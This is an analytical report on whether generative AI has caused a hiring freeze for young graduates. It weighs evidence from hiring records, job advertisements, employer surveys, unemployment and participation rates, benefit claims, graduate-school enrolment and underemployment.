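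The claim that employers singled out young recruits also needs care because hiring rates fell for young and older workers alike, in both exposed and other industries. Young people change jobs more often, so their employment depends much more on a steady flow of new hires. If an employer normally hires 50 young workers a year for every 100 it has, and 10 older workers for every 100, cutting both rates by a fifth leaves it with 10 fewer young workers per 100 and 2 fewer older ones. The same proportional cut therefore shrinks the young group five times as fast.

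Comparing the hiring of young and older workers seems to have missed the decline in young employment. Between early 2023 and mid-2025, retained hires of 22- to 24-year-olds in AI-exposed industries fell by almost the same proportion as those of older workers, after allowing for the trend in other industries. The gap was about 1%, and it was about 4% in the third quarter of 2025, but neither was distinguishable from zero. Over the same periods, the employment gap grew from 7% to 14%. Tucker did find a sudden drop, relative to older workers, in young workers hired as backfills, which replace employees who have left.

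The QWI would therefore be a good source for an early warning if they were published sooner. In November 2026, Meng and Chen had complete data on hires and separations only through the third quarter of 2025. Tucker's paper, which dates the drop in hires to the end of 2022, appeared in April 2026.

### Job advertisements

Employers usually advertise a job before they fill it, so a freeze should appear in vacancies before it appears in hires. Lightcast collects job advertisements from company websites and job boards, and researchers have used its data to test whether demand for AI-exposed work fell after ChatGPT's release.

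In a study for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and dropped sharply over the rest of the year. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations began to fall only in November, about seven months after advertisements peaked. Iscenko and Millet argue that employment fell as a delayed result of a hiring slowdown that began before ChatGPT existed, and that a one-year hiring freeze is enough by itself to shrink the number of workers aged 22–25 by a quarter.

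*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, reaches a similar view. It uses Anthropic's observed-exposure score to compare job advertisements for more and less exposed occupations in every quarter from 2018 to 2025. The gap between the two groups opened before 2022, did not widen any faster after ChatGPT's release, and stabilised after 2023. If AI had reduced demand, the groups should have moved together until late 2022 and then diverged. Within the exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior roles also showed no clear divergence. That is consistent with the QWI, where hires of young and older workers in exposed industries fell together.

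Counting advertisements can miss changes in the jobs themselves. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to score the tasks in 9.4 million US advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 for exposure to AI, so two advertisements for the same occupation could have different scores. The average exposure of advertised work fell during 2023 and later partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer exposed types of job, 39% from employers changing the tasks within the same type of job, and the rest from the two combined. Tasks changed more in junior roles than in senior ones. If an employer still advertises for a junior analyst but now expects her to check AI's work instead of writing first drafts, the count stays the same, although the job may have become harder for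 a new graduate to get.

AI may also be making advertisements a worse guide to hiring. In a large experiment on an online labour market, Wiles and Horton (*Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*) offered a random group of first-time employers an AI-written first draft of their job advertisement. Those employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but they did not hire more people. The additional advertisements came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and AI-assisted advertisements were more generic. If advertisements rise by 19% and hires do not change, hires per advertisement fall by 16%. The participants were new to a single platform, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large employers with recruitment departments.

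Some advertisements are "ghost jobs" with no real vacancy behind them. These predate generative AI, and *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (2024) links their growth to the very low cost of posting another advertisement online. They are hard to identify from outside, because an employer that leaves an advertisement up for months can say it has not found a good candidate. Official counts of job openings can't separate them from genuine vacancies either. Wiles suggested to MIT Sloan that platforms could charge employers as little as ten cents to use AI when writing an advertisement, to discourage those with no interest in hiring.

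Both problems keep the number of advertisements up while hiring falls, which would delay a warning. They might also help explain why the New York Fed's gap stopped widening after 2023, if employers of exposed workers were quicker to use AI to write advertisements, but nobody has tested this. They are a less likely explanation for the early fall in 2022, because inflated postings would have hidden it.

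### Employers' hiring plans

Employers plan their hiring before they advertise jobs. The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) asks US companies in the autumn how many graduates they expect to hire the following year, and asks again in the spring. In autumn 2022, employers planned to hire nearly 15% more graduates from the Class of 2023 than from the year before. By spring, the planned increase was 3.9%, according to NACE's *Job Outlook 2023 Spring Update* (2023). The survey picked up a slowdown at about the time hires fell in Tucker's records, but a forecast that shrinks by three-quarters in a few months gives little advance warning.

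Hiring plans for the Class of 2026 moved the other way. In autumn 2025, employers expected to hire 1.6% more graduates than the year before (Whitford, *Jobs Report*, 2025). By the following spring, they expected to hire 5.6% more (NACE, *Employers Expect to Hire 5.6% More New College Graduates This Year*, 2026). The spring survey had 185 respondents, and the NACE members among them were 19.9% of those eligible (NACE, *Employers Say New Grads Are Largely Prepared for Work*, 2026). In so small a sample, a change of a few points could come from which companies happened to reply. The percentages also have the same weakness as the hiring rate, because they compare each year only with the one before. An employer that had cut its graduate intake from 100 to 80 and then raised it by 5.6% would still be hiring only 84.

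Larger employers accounted for most of the improvement. Those with more than 5,000 staff planned 8.7% more hires, according to NACE's *Outlook Brightens for College Class of 2026 Entry Level Hiring* (2026). The *College Hiring Outlook 2026 Report* (2026), from a survey by Drexel University's LeBow business school, gives a much bleaker picture, with employers' optimism at its lowest in more than a decade. But it shows the same split by size, as employers with fewer than 500 staff were about 30% more likely than the largest ones to have no plans to hire recent graduates. A survey that reaches mainly big campus recruiters could therefore show healthy hiring even as small firms stop hiring graduates.

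NACE's *The Impact of AI on the Early-career Labor Market* reports that just over a quarter of employers in its spring survey said AI had reduced the need for tasks that entry-level staff used to do. Slightly more than half had discussed using AI to replace some of that work. Neither figure measures how many jobs employers have cut.

The New York Fed's surveys of businesses in its region show how far firms' expectations about AI can differ from results. *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) reports that in September 2025 firms expected AI to bring more layoffs and bigger cuts to hiring plans, especially for workers with degrees. A year later, *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) found that the share of service firms using AI had risen from 40% to more than 60%, but layoffs remained uncommon. Some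 firms had reduced hiring because of AI, and others had hired people to help them use it.

*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) tested the link between employers' opinions and hiring more directly, through an experiment in Germany. Researchers gave a random group of employers information that changed their beliefs about AI, then tracked job advertisements on the country's largest vacancy database from April to August 2025. The information made employers more likely to plan to adopt AI, but had no effect on how many workers they planned to hire or dismiss, or on whether they advertised a job. A later effect is possible, since four months is a short time for a firm to reorganise its work.

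## What do unemployment and participation figures miss about graduates without a first job?

Hiring records and job advertisements show what employers do. Economists use household surveys to find out what happens to the graduates employers don't hire, but press reports usually cite only one figure from these surveys, the unemployment rate. That rate has risen for recent graduates, but it can miss much of the harm caused by a hiring freeze.

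### Graduates now have higher unemployment than other workers

The best-known series is the New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, which covers people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). It had been 3.6% in March 2019 and 5.6% in March 2026. The rate for all workers was about one percentage point lower than the graduates' third-quarter rate, at 4.2% in September 2026, according to SparkyData's *Most of New York City's recent unemployment gap* (2026).

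New graduates usually had lower unemployment than the average worker through the 1990s and early 2000s, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. Will Raderman, in a guest post for the research group Employ America, dates the reversal to late 2018. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, uses a 12-month average and dates it to early 2019. Both dates are well over three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

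The gap later grew, reaching two points in 2025 according to Raderman, and in June 2026 Olson described it as the widest on record. Graduates' lead in employment was also shrinking before ChatGPT's release. Raderman calculates that in the summer of 2021 the share of recent graduates in work exceeded the share of all workers by 12.1 points. The lead narrowed by 0.6 points before the release and by another point in the following year, when few businesses reported using AI. AI can't have started this decline, but it could have added to it later.

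Unemployment rates also depend on who counts as a graduate. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, counts only people whose highest qualification is a four-year degree. According to AcademicJobs, the institute's rate for this group rose from 4.0% in July 2023 to 5.3% in March 2026, compared with peaks of 7.1% in May 2010 and 13.4% in June 2020. The recent rise is small by the standard of past recessions.

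Outside the US, official youth unemployment rates are less precise because they group graduates with teenagers. Unemployment among 15- to 24-year-olds in the euro area was 15.1% in early 2026, 0.6 percentage points above its 2023 average, according to figures collected in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). Most people in that age group have no degree, so the overall rate could easily hide a freeze in graduate hiring.

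### The survey files unemployed people under their last job

The obvious way to look for AI's effect on unemployment is to compare exposed occupations with unexposed ones. Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic did this and found that unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations had stayed flat. A policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR reports that, among workers of all ages, unemployment has risen in the most exposed occupations, but no faster than in the least exposed.

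These comparisons can detect people who lost an AI-exposed job, but they mostly miss people who never got one, because the CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job and records no occupation for first-time jobseekers. Atkinson and Yamco therefore chose not to measure AI exposure by the past occupations of the unemployed.

The misfiling can even reverse the apparent effect. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each have 950 employed and 50 unemployed people, an unemployment rate of 5%. Twenty new graduates then fail to get exposed jobs. Eight have never worked, and twelve have worked only in shops and cafés. The eight drop out of the comparison, and the twelve raise unexposed unemployment to 62 out of 1,012, or 6.1%. The exposed rate stays at 5%, so an analyst would conclude that exposed workers were doing better.

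The group most affected by this problem has been growing. At one point in summer 2025, new entrants to the workforce made up a larger share of the unemployed than at any time since the late 1980s, according to a Washington Post report quoted by FlowingData (2026). New entrants include school leavers as well as graduates.

Graduates without a first job can still be sorted by what they studied. Raderman compared unemployment by subject in 2023 with the average for 2017 and 2018. Computer science, computer engineering and chemistry graduates were doing worse, but graduates in mathematics, accounting and business analytics, which also have high AI exposure, were doing better. Because the comparison includes people still looking for a first job, it is a fairer test than one based on past occupations, but it ends before most of the decline in the payroll records.

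Even if surveys classified every jobless graduate correctly, the effect would be too small to see in the national unemployment rate. Atkinson and Yamco found that the share of 20- to 24-year-olds in the third of occupations most exposed to AI fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. That age group is about 9% of the labour force. If each missing job had added one unemployed person, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

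### Benefit claims need a previous job too

Unemployment insurance claims are available sooner than most official data and cover every claimant instead of a sample. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses them to build a monthly tracker with the state's Employment Development Department (EDD). Claimants choose their previous occupation from a menu, and the researchers assign it an AI exposure score. Scores in the top quarter count as high exposure.

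To test whether the tracker could detect layoffs due to AI, researchers looked at six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs. Before the layoff dates, workers leaving these firms filed about 100 claims a week. Claims then jumped, mostly among people from jobs highly exposed to AI, and roughly 58% of those affected filed within ten weeks.

The same test shows why benefit claims are a poor guide to a hiring freeze. At that filing rate, dismissing 1,000 people would lead to about 580 claims, while not hiring 1,000 graduates would lead to almost none, because first-time jobseekers don't qualify for benefits. Many eligible people don't claim either. Fortune reported that nearly 75% of unemployed people in the US did not apply for benefits in 2022.

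Hyman and colleagues found no surge in California unemployment claims from AI-exposed occupations up to May 2026. These occupations made up 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8% in 2017–2019, but the researchers found no statistically significant increase in their share. Claims from young people in exposed jobs did not rise disproportionately, which the researchers consider unsurprising because young workers are less likely to claim. The tracker would show the same result whether AI had left young people unharmed or kept them from being hired in the first place.

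Monthly unemployment claims from people with a bachelor's degree and a previous job highly exposed to AI rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were about 16,000 in May 2026. The 2023 peak came while technology firms were reversing their pandemic-era hiring, so AI is not the most likely cause. Hyman and colleagues find it harder to explain the later elevated claims with that reversal, but they don't confidently attribute them to AI.

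These claimants are graduates of all ages. The ADP payroll records show no excess departures among young workers in exposed jobs, so layoffs may be affecting established graduates while a hiring freeze affects new ones. A graduate who does qualify may also be misclassified. As California EDD's *AI and the Labor Market* explains, the tracker uses the claimant's most recent job, so someone who loses café work while looking for an analyst job is counted among the low-exposure claims.

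### People who stop searching leave the count

Suppose that of 100 recent graduates, 76 work, 4 are looking for work and 20 are doing neither. The unemployment rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. The employment rate, or employment-to-population ratio, is the share of all 100 who work, or 76%. Five of the workers then lose their jobs. The table shows how much the measured result depends on what they do next.

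| | Working | Searching | Neither | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 76 | 4 | 20 | 5.0% | 80% | 76% |
| The five search for work | 71 | 9 | 20 | 11.3% | 80% | 71% |
| The five stop searching | 71 | 4 | 25 | 5.3% | 75% | 71% |
| The five stop, and so does one earlier searcher | 71 | 3 | 26 | 4.1% | 74% | 71% |
| The five take café jobs | 76 | 4 | 20 | 5.0% | 80% | 76% |

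In the third row, five people have lost their jobs, and the unemployment rate has risen by a third of a point only because the same four searchers are now a share of 75 people instead of 80. In the fourth row, the rate falls below where it started. The arithmetic is the same if the five are new graduates who replace five older graduates in the group and never find a job.

A shrinking labour force lowered national unemployment in June, as it did in November 2026. The rate dropped slightly to 4.2% even though employers added only 57,000 jobs, about half of what economists had expected. *Black and Hispanic College Graduates Face a Tougher Job Market* (2026), from the US community investment coalition NCRC, reports that over 200,000 unemployed people had left the labour force.

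Unless the five graduates find other work, the employment rate falls by five points regardless of how they respond. That is why the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* recommends it over the unemployment and participation rates. But the employment rate doesn't reveal underemployment, as the last row shows, and it doesn't distinguish graduates who have chosen to study for a master's degree from those who have given up on finding work.

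### A test with the class of 2026

BlackRock chief executive Larry Fink warned that 2026 graduates could face the highest unemployment in years even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this warning with CPS data for June, July and August 2026. They argue that 2026 may be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough for its effect on new graduates to be detectable.

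Fairlie and Wu studied people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree and who were no longer studying. In previous years, this group's unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher in the three summer months than in the rest of the year, because a whole class starts looking for work at once. Comparing August with March would therefore show a sharp rise in unemployment every year, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers.

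Fairlie and Wu widened the definition of unemployment to include graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking, perhaps because they are moving house or haven't started applying. They call these people the "sidelined unemployed". Including them raises recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points.

In the example above, if 2 of the 20 graduates outside the labour force want a job, the wider measure counts them in both the unemployed and the labour force, which gives a rate of 6 out of 82, or 7.3%. If the five who lost work stop searching but still want a job, the wider rate rises to 11 out of 82, or 13.4%, while the official rate reaches only 5.3%.

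Neither measure jumped in summer 2026. Unemployment rose in June and fell in July and August, as it had in earlier years. Fairlie and Wu compared the change for recent graduates with that for older graduates, to account for anything affecting everyone with a degree. They also compared it with the change for young people without degrees, to account for anything affecting everyone that age. They found no statistically significant rise relative to either group, even when they included the sidelined unemployed.

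The main comparison uses everyone in the age group, so it includes graduates who have never worked. It is the best available evidence against a sudden collapse in the prospects of the class of 2026, but weaker evidence against a slow decline. The baseline includes the summers of 2023, 2024 and 2025, so if AI had already reduced hiring in those years, 2026 would stand out only if hiring had become considerably worse. The comparison found no significant rise, but a survey of this size could miss a real one.

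Comparing graduates with young people without degrees can also understate AI's effect on unemployment. Graduates who can't get professional work can take jobs that non-graduates would otherwise have had, as a reader commented under the Economic Innovation Group's post. AI would then raise unemployment in both groups, narrowing the difference between them. The same objection applies to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* series. It argues that AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise in unemployment because the rise was similar among young people with and without degrees, although graduates' jobs are far more exposed to AI.

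Fairlie and Wu also tested whether unemployment rose more in 2026 in occupations with high AI exposure or more scope for remote work. They found some evidence of a link with remote work. Because the test relies on occupations, it provides little evidence about first-time jobseekers.

### Participation gives mixed signals

Between April 2023 and December 2025, the employment rate fell further for recent graduates than for 18- to 24-year-olds as a whole, according to the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026). The unemployment rate gives the opposite ranking:

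| Change in percentage points | Employment rate | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent graduates | −3.23 | +1.98 | −1.58 |
| All aged 18–24 | −2.24 | +3.51 | −0.35 |
| All aged 25–64 | +0.15 | +0.63 | +0.68 |

The employment rate equals the participation rate multiplied by the share of the labour force that is not unemployed. On that basis, higher unemployment accounts for roughly half of the fall in graduates' employment rate. The rest came from people leaving or never joining the labour force, which the unemployment rate does not measure. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, unemployment accounts for most of the fall.

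Other sources disagree about whether graduates are leaving the labour force. The Economic Innovation Group found that graduates aged 22 to 25 were participating at about the same rate as in mid-2023, while more young people without degrees had given up looking. The Economic Policy Institute reports that a growing share of young graduates are seeking work, but that their employment has not kept up.

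Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement over whether participation fell. The St. Louis Fed compared April 2023, when the US labour market was at its strongest, with a single month in late 2025. The Economic Policy Institute used 12-month averages for people aged 22 to 27, including those still enrolled in education. A fall in participation that appears under one reasonable method but not another is a weak basis for a warning.

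Changes in participation can also distort comparisons between groups. Graduates aged 22 to 27 have lost much of their unemployment advantage over young people without degrees, but their lead in the employment rate barely changed, from 10.6 points in 2006 to 10.7 points in the first half of 2025, according to InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*. Participation must therefore have fallen among non-graduates relative to graduates. Non-graduates who stopped searching lowered their group's unemployment rate, which made graduates look worse by comparison.

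### When participation would move first

What these figures miss depends on whether graduates look for work. Someone who finishes university in May and applies for jobs in June raises the unemployment rate at once, while participation is the same as if she had been hired. Most graduates probably do search during a short hiring freeze, so unemployment rises before participation falls.

Participation falls first when graduates don't look for work because they don't expect to find it. A student who hears in the autumn that recruiters have cut their intake may apply for a master's degree instead of looking for a job. Another may move back in with her parents and put off applying. Neither is counted as unemployed, so participation can fall while unemployment stays flat.

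In a long hiring freeze, unemployment can rise first and participation fall later. If the five people in the example search for a year and then give up, the unemployment rate goes from 5.0% to 11.3% and back to 5.3%, while the employment rate stays at 71% in both years. The second-year drop in unemployment would look like a near-complete recovery, even though none of the five had found a job. The fall in participation from 80% to 75% would show that they had stopped looking.

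Participation is also harder to measure precisely than unemployment for this group. In a simple random sample of 1,000 graduates with the starting figures above, the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points for the participation rate and 0.8 for the unemployment rate. A fall in participation therefore has to be larger than a rise in unemployment to stand out from sampling noise, and it may take longer to confirm even if it begins earlier.

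## Does enrolment in universities and graduate schools give a warning?

Some graduates who leave the labour force go back to university, so enrolment might reveal a hiring freeze that unemployment figures miss. But a freeze can push enrolment up or down. Graduates who can't find work may apply for a master's degree or law school, which raises postgraduate numbers. Younger students may avoid subjects that lead to jobs they expect AI to take, which lowers enrolment in those subjects. In the US, law school applications have risen and computing enrolment has fallen, but both changes have other plausible causes.

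### Why a hiring freeze makes study cheaper

The cost of a course includes the pay a student gives up to take it. Suppose tuition for a one-year master's is $25,000 and a graduate job pays $50,000. A student with a 90% chance of getting that job immediately gives up $45,000 on average, so the year costs her $70,000. If a hiring freeze cuts her chance to 60%, she gives up $30,000 on average, and the cost falls to $55,000 with no change in tuition.

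A downturn also makes it harder for students to find money to live on. Dellas and Sakellaris found that US college enrolment still rises in bad times, so the fall in forgone pay matters more than the difficulty of funding study. The balance is less certain for postgraduates. Bedard and Herman (2006) point out in *Who Goes to Graduate/Professional School?* that more applicants compete for stipends in a downturn, so all but the strongest may receive less support.

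Research on past recessions may overstate how many graduates would return to study during a hiring freeze caused by AI. A graduate who studies through a recession can expect the jobs to return. If AI has permanently removed junior analyst posts, graduates give up less pay by taking a master's degree that leads to those posts, but the degree is also worth less.

### What graduates did in past downturns

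Bedard and Herman used a survey of 40,402 people who earned US science or engineering degrees between 1990 and 2000. They matched each person to the unemployment rate among 20- to 24-year-olds in the state and year of graduation. The table gives the three largest responses to a one-point rise in that rate:

| | Usual share enrolled | Change in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
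| Men, PhD | 4% | +0.15 | 0.07 |
| Men, master's | 18% | −0.58 | 0.30 |
| Women, professional school (such as law or medicine) | 6% | +0.21 | 0.13 |

Bedard and Herman found that for every 1,000 male graduates, a one-point rise in unemployment meant one or two more PhD students and about six fewer master's students. Men with high grades accounted for both changes. Bedard and Herman suggest that some of these men chose a PhD over a master's when jobs were scarce, and that fewer employers paid for part-time master's courses. The rise in women's enrolment depended on how the model was set up, so they concluded that women's enrolment did not follow the business cycle.

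Johnson (2013), in *The Impact of Business Cycle Fluctuations on Graduate School Enrollment*, found almost the reverse with CPS data. Women's graduate enrolment rose in downturns, while men's did not respond. Johnson studied all graduate enrolment, not just that of recent science and engineering graduates, which may explain part of the disagreement. Weak job markets also moved students of both sexes from full-time to part-time courses, so a count of full-time students could fall even as more people enrolled.

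Unemployment seems to affect enrolment more among people without degrees than among graduates. A research review by Barrow and Davis (2012) cites a finding that a 1% rise in adult unemployment was associated with a 4% rise in full-time enrolment at two-year community colleges. Research has not settled whether a hiring freeze would raise or lower master's enrolment among graduates.

### Law school applications

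Law school applications are the fastest of these indicators. The Law School Admission Council updates its count within a day or so, and LSAC (2026) gives these totals for people who had applied to US law schools by 10 November:

| Year of entry | Applicants by 10 November of the year before | Change on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16,174 | |
| 2024 | 15,754 | −2.6% |
| 2025 | 19,493 | +23.7% |
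| 2026 | 24,308 | +24.7% |
| 2027 | 26,740 | +10.0% |

Early counts exaggerate the growth, because people have been applying earlier. For 2026 entry, the 25% lead over the previous year in November had shrunk to 18.9% by mid-February, according to TaxProf Blog's *67% Through the Fall 2026 Law School Admissions Season* (2026). LSAC later reported that the November count was 30% of the final count, which implies about 81,000 applicants in total. AccessLex Institute (2026), a legal education nonprofit, counted 76,500 for 2025, so the full-year rise was probably nearer 6%. The 10% lead for 2027 could shrink too.

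The number of law school applicants rose 18% in 2025, the biggest increase since 2004 according to AccessLex. But law schools admitted only 65% of that year's applicants, the lowest rate since 2006, which means many of them will have had to look for work instead.

A shortage of graduate jobs is one possible cause of the boom in law school applications. The test-preparation company Kaplan (2025) attributes the boom to politics, though it sells courses to applicants and so has a commercial interest. US politics is a less obvious explanation for the rise in Canada, where LSAC counted 33% more applicants than two years earlier. Fear of AI is not an obvious explanation either, since junior lawyers do a lot of the research and drafting that AI does well.

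### Master's enrolment, with and without international students

The most complete US enrolment counts come from the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects student data from colleges. Its Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) puts graduate enrolment in autumn 2025 at 3.2 million, down 0.3% on the year. The center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports a further 1.6% fall in autumn 2026, with master's students down 3.7% and doctoral students down 0.5%. These totals show no surge in graduates returning to study.

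A government survey separates domestic from international students and gives a different picture for 2025. NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, covers science, engineering and health:

| Full-time master's students | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
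| US citizens and permanent residents | 154,190 | 178,812 | 164,019 | 171,182 | 184,096 |
| Temporary visa holders | 100,342 | 108,142 | 165,952 | 150,855 | 112,205 |

Enrolment of domestic students rose 7.5% in 2025, while enrolment of visa holders fell 26%. Domestic enrolment also jumped when the pandemic hit the job market and fell back as the market recovered, which is consistent with graduates returning to study when jobs are scarce. The 2025 rise is the best sign in the enrolment data that they are doing so again. But it is not specific to AI, because the figures include health courses, and universities that lost international students may have admitted more domestic ones.

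Visa policy explains much of the international decline. WTOP's *U.S. International Student Enrollment Is Down* (2025) reports that the State Department stopped scheduling new student visa appointments for a month from May 2025, and that President Trump suspended entry from 12 countries in June. The IIE's *Four Things To Know About the Fall 2025 Snapshot* reports 12% fewer international graduate students that autumn, close to the 13% fall in the NCSES figures. The Clearinghouse's 5.9% fall is much smaller than both, so its data probably miss many international students. For 2026, the Council of Graduate Schools' *2026 International Flash Survey Brief* (2026) reports another drop in international applications, steepest for master's courses.

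Since 1 July 2026, new rules have also capped federal graduate loans and ended the Grad PLUS loan scheme, according to Puresource News. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide* (2026) lists the loan limits among the pressures on enrolment that autumn. They can't be the whole cause of the decline in master's enrolment, which had already fallen 1.3% in the spring, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026). But they could keep graduates without jobs from going back to study, in which case a hiring freeze would not show up in enrolment.

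### Where the 8% and 14% falls in computing come from

*Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (National Student Clearinghouse, 2026) shows that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information sciences, a wider category than computer science, fell 8.4% at four-year colleges from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Graduate enrolment fell 14.0% from autumn 2024 to autumn 2025. Reports that computer science enrolment fell 8% among undergraduates and 14% among graduate students combine these figures from different terms. The preliminary figures for autumn 2026 are a fall of 12.4% at four-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students.

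Visa rules could account for the whole graduate decline. International students make up 77% of US computer science master's graduates, according to The PIE News. If their share of enrolment is similar, an 18% fall in their numbers would reduce the total by 14% even if domestic enrolment did not change (0.77 × 18% = 14%). Across science, engineering and health, the number of full-time and part-time master's students on visas fell 23%.

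Most of the decline in undergraduate computer science enrolment must come from domestic students choosing something else. Only 13% of computer science undergraduates were international students in the Computing Research Association's annual survey of university computing departments. The Clearinghouse also found that undergraduate international enrolment across all subjects rose 3.2% in autumn 2025.

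It is less clear how many students are avoiding computing altogether. In 83 departments that the Computing Research Association has tracked since 2020, new computer science majors fell 12.9% in 2025 but were still 19% above their 2020 level. However, the association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that new bachelor's students across all computing fields rose 1.2% in a different set of 95 departments. Some students may be switching to related degrees. Data science and data analytics had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse.

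The 83 departments awarded a record number of computer science degrees in 2025, up 12.8%, reflecting enrolment about four years earlier. More new programmers were looking for work just as employers were hiring fewer, which would make jobs harder to find even without AI. The smaller intakes will graduate in about four years, and their job prospects could improve even if employers hire no more people than now.

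### Students react to what they read

Students choosing a subject at 18 have no inside knowledge of employers' hiring plans. In a poll reported in Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), 16% of students, and 25% of those in technology, had changed their major because of AI's possible impact. But 79% of the high school students surveyed for *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) said generative AI had not influenced whether they would study computing. The polls asked different people about different decisions, and neither measures job prospects.

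If news of falling employment among young programmers puts students off computing, the drop in enrolment isn't independent evidence of a hiring freeze, and adding it to the payroll figures would count the same evidence twice. Students might also overreact, or react to forecasts that never come true. A registered trial, *Adapting to AI*, will tell randomly chosen undergraduates how AI has changed various occupations and track their choice of major. It has no results yet, and it won't test whether the information is right.

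Students don't seem to be avoiding AI-exposed subjects in general, although Lichtenberg (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis that finds them leaving the most exposed majors. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* finds no general shift away from exposed majors, and notes that engineering, which also scores as exposed, did not decline as computer science did. Business enrolment rose in early data for autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Higher Ed Enrollment Continues Its Comeback After Pandemic-Era Dip* (2025), although many business graduates go into exposed office work. A decline confined to computing looks more like a response to bad news about one industry than a response to AI exposure in general.

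### How study can hide a freeze

Jobless graduates who stop looking for work to take a full-time course lower the unemployment rate. Some of the most careful studies leave these people out. Fairlie and Wu's test of the class of 2026 excluded anyone still studying, so a graduate who responded to a hiring freeze by starting a master's that summer would not appear in it. The Economic Policy Institute's series excludes people with higher degrees, so anyone who completes a master's leaves it permanently, while the New York Fed's series keeps them.

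The rise in master's enrolment has very little effect on the national unemployment rate. Domestic master's enrolment in science, engineering and health, including part-time students, rose by about 18,000 in 2025. Even if all the additional students would otherwise have been unemployed, the national rate would have been only 0.01 percentage points higher. The effect on the unemployment rate of a single graduating class could be much larger.

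### What pattern would count as evidence

The possible causes should affect different students:

| Cause | Domestic master's students | International master's students | Undergraduates in computing | Undergraduates in other exposed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring freeze in AI-exposed work | Up, mainly from exposed subjects | Unclear | Down | Down |
| Weak job market for all graduates | Up from all subjects | Unclear | Little change | Little change |
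| Visa restrictions | Little change, or up if places need filling | Down | Slightly down | Slightly down |
| Tighter student loans | Down | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Bad news about programming jobs | Little change | Little change | Down | Little change |
| **What happened in 2025** | Up in science, engineering and health | Down | Down | Up in business and engineering |

No single cause fits the last row, but visa restrictions, bad news about programming and a generally weak job market could together produce it without a hiring freeze specific to AI-exposed work. The evidence for such a freeze would be stronger if domestic graduates in exposed subjects, such as accounting, returned to study at a rising rate while nursing and teaching graduates did not. Undergraduate enrolment would also have to fall across exposed subjects, and only after hiring in the matching jobs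 had fallen. National totals can't show which graduates are returning to study, because they don't link postgraduates to their first degree. The survey Bedard and Herman used made that link, so a similar survey of today's graduates could test this.

A test based on graduate enrolment would confirm a hiring freeze long after it began. Someone who fails to find work in the summer of 2026 and applies to graduate school that autumn will usually start in autumn 2027. NCSES published its autumn 2025 figures in November 2026, so on the same schedule that student would first appear in the figures in late 2028.

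## Are graduates ending up in different occupations?

Many graduates who can't find the job they trained for take another one. For example, an accounting graduate might apply to audit firms for three months and then accept a job in a clothes shop. The monthly household survey would record her as employed, and the Census Bureau's hiring counts would include her like any other new hire. Payroll records would show one more young worker in a job with low AI exposure, but not her degree. To identify cases like hers, researchers have to compare her job with her education or with the jobs earlier accounting graduates took, or compare her pay with theirs.

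### Underemployment has barely moved

The most familiar of these comparisons is underemployment, when a graduate works in a job that does not normally require a degree. The New York Fed uses the O*NET occupational database to classify an occupation as a graduate job if at least half the people doing it say a bachelor's degree is necessary. The underemployment rate is the share of employed graduates aged 22 to 27 who work in any other occupation. The series excludes current students and averages three months of survey data, according to Poleg's *Recent Graduate Underemployment*.

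The underemployment rate among recent graduates was 41.5% in early 2026 and had reached 42.5% by the third quarter, according to *College graduate unemployment eases*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *42% of America's recent college grads*, reports earlier rates of 42.4% in November 2025 and 43.4% in October 2020, a pandemic-era high. The Economic Policy Institute notes that the rate has risen only slightly in three years and remains lower than in 2017 or in the aftermath of the 2008 recession. If AI is pushing graduates into non-graduate work, it has not yet pushed enough of them to make this rate unusual.

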